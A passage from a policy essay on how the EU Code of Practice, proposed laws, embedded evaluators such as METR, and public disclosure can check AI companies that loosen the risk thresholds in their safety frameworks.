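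**The EU Code of Practice** is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to the state of the art, assess them at least once a year, and record how and why they change them. They must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

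The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

Of the three, therefore, only the EU rules could make weakening a framework a breach in itself. But the terms "acceptable" and "state of the art" are very open to interpretation. If all the leading companies loosened their thresholds together, the "state of the art" standard might become less strict too.

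The Code also encourages companies to commit themselves in advance. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company could likewise record which findings would justify raising a threshold.

These duties also may not cover a company's most demanding promises. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under both California law and the EU Code, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53. On a plain reading, either company could weaken a voluntary promise without owing California an explanation, as long as the legal document stayed the same. Google DeepMind has only one framework, so it probably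 could not do this.

A national law could take the final decision away from companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a company that thought an alarm was false would have to persuade a regulator.

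Anthropic's chief executive supports something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would answer the company's objection that stopping alone is futile. But it would shift the pressure to loosen thresholds from company boards to the regulator, and official enforcers can be lenient, as they have been with the European deficit rules.

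### Can outside evaluators judge an alarm?

Evaluators can now see much more of the evidence than they could in the summer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

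The earlier review terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal version to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The automated research alarm shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which the threshold applied. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without METR, the public would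 not have known how close Anthropic's decision was.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that outsiders must trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

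Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing is weak evidence of that because Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have more power. They work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its opinion. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own a stake in the company or depend on it financially, but an evaluator may still hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing access.

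The larger gap is that neither company's amendment rules include an evaluator's review of threshold changes. An evaluator with enough access could check why earlier alarms were benign and publish its view before the company changed the threshold.

This would not settle every case, since even METR could not say firmly whether the July models had crossed the automated research threshold. So the rule would also need to specify what happens when an evaluator is unsure, and keeping the old threshold is the safer default.

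### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for relying on disclosure is that it lets a company fix mistakes quickly. Anthropic took only 37 days to clarify what version 3.0 of its policy meant by doubling AI progress, after readers pointed out the ambiguity. A regulator might have taken longer to approve the correction, and a company that needs permission for every change may write vaguer rules to begin with.

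A company can also disclose information to people who have some influence over it, such as its employees. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, promises not to retaliate against staff who report possible breaches, and does not let contracts stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can object to a problem before customers or journalists know about it.

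Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that Anthropic had specifically warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, people who treated the policy as binding misunderstood it, and the system was designed to allow open revision.

Disclosure usually comes too late to stop a change. Critics objected to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, but it stayed in force. The August edition of Anthropic's Risk Report covers both thresholds the company had revised since the previous edition, but those changes had already taken effect when it was published.

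The reasons a company gives can also be too vague to assess. The only reason in the changelog for the May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A company could give that reason for a bad change as well as a good one.

Most current arrangements only make the loosening of a threshold visible. These include changelogs, the two state laws and Anthropic's yearly outside review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. Embedded evaluators may slow a company somewhat, because managers know that a weak argument could end up in a published report. Only the Trust's veto over marginal-risk arguments, the OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision, and the European Commission's enforcement powers could stop an unjustified change.

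Disclosure is probably enough when a company tightens a threshold or clarifies its wording. It is much less adequate when a company raises a threshold, because the best evidence for raising it comes from detailed tests of dangerous abilities. Companies often have good reasons to keep those results secret, so the public would have to take the most important evidence on trust.

Before a company loosens a threshold, it should therefore have to get agreement from someone who can see the secret evidence and does not profit from the release. Anthropic could give this role to the Trust by requiring its approval for any such change, instead of only consulting it.
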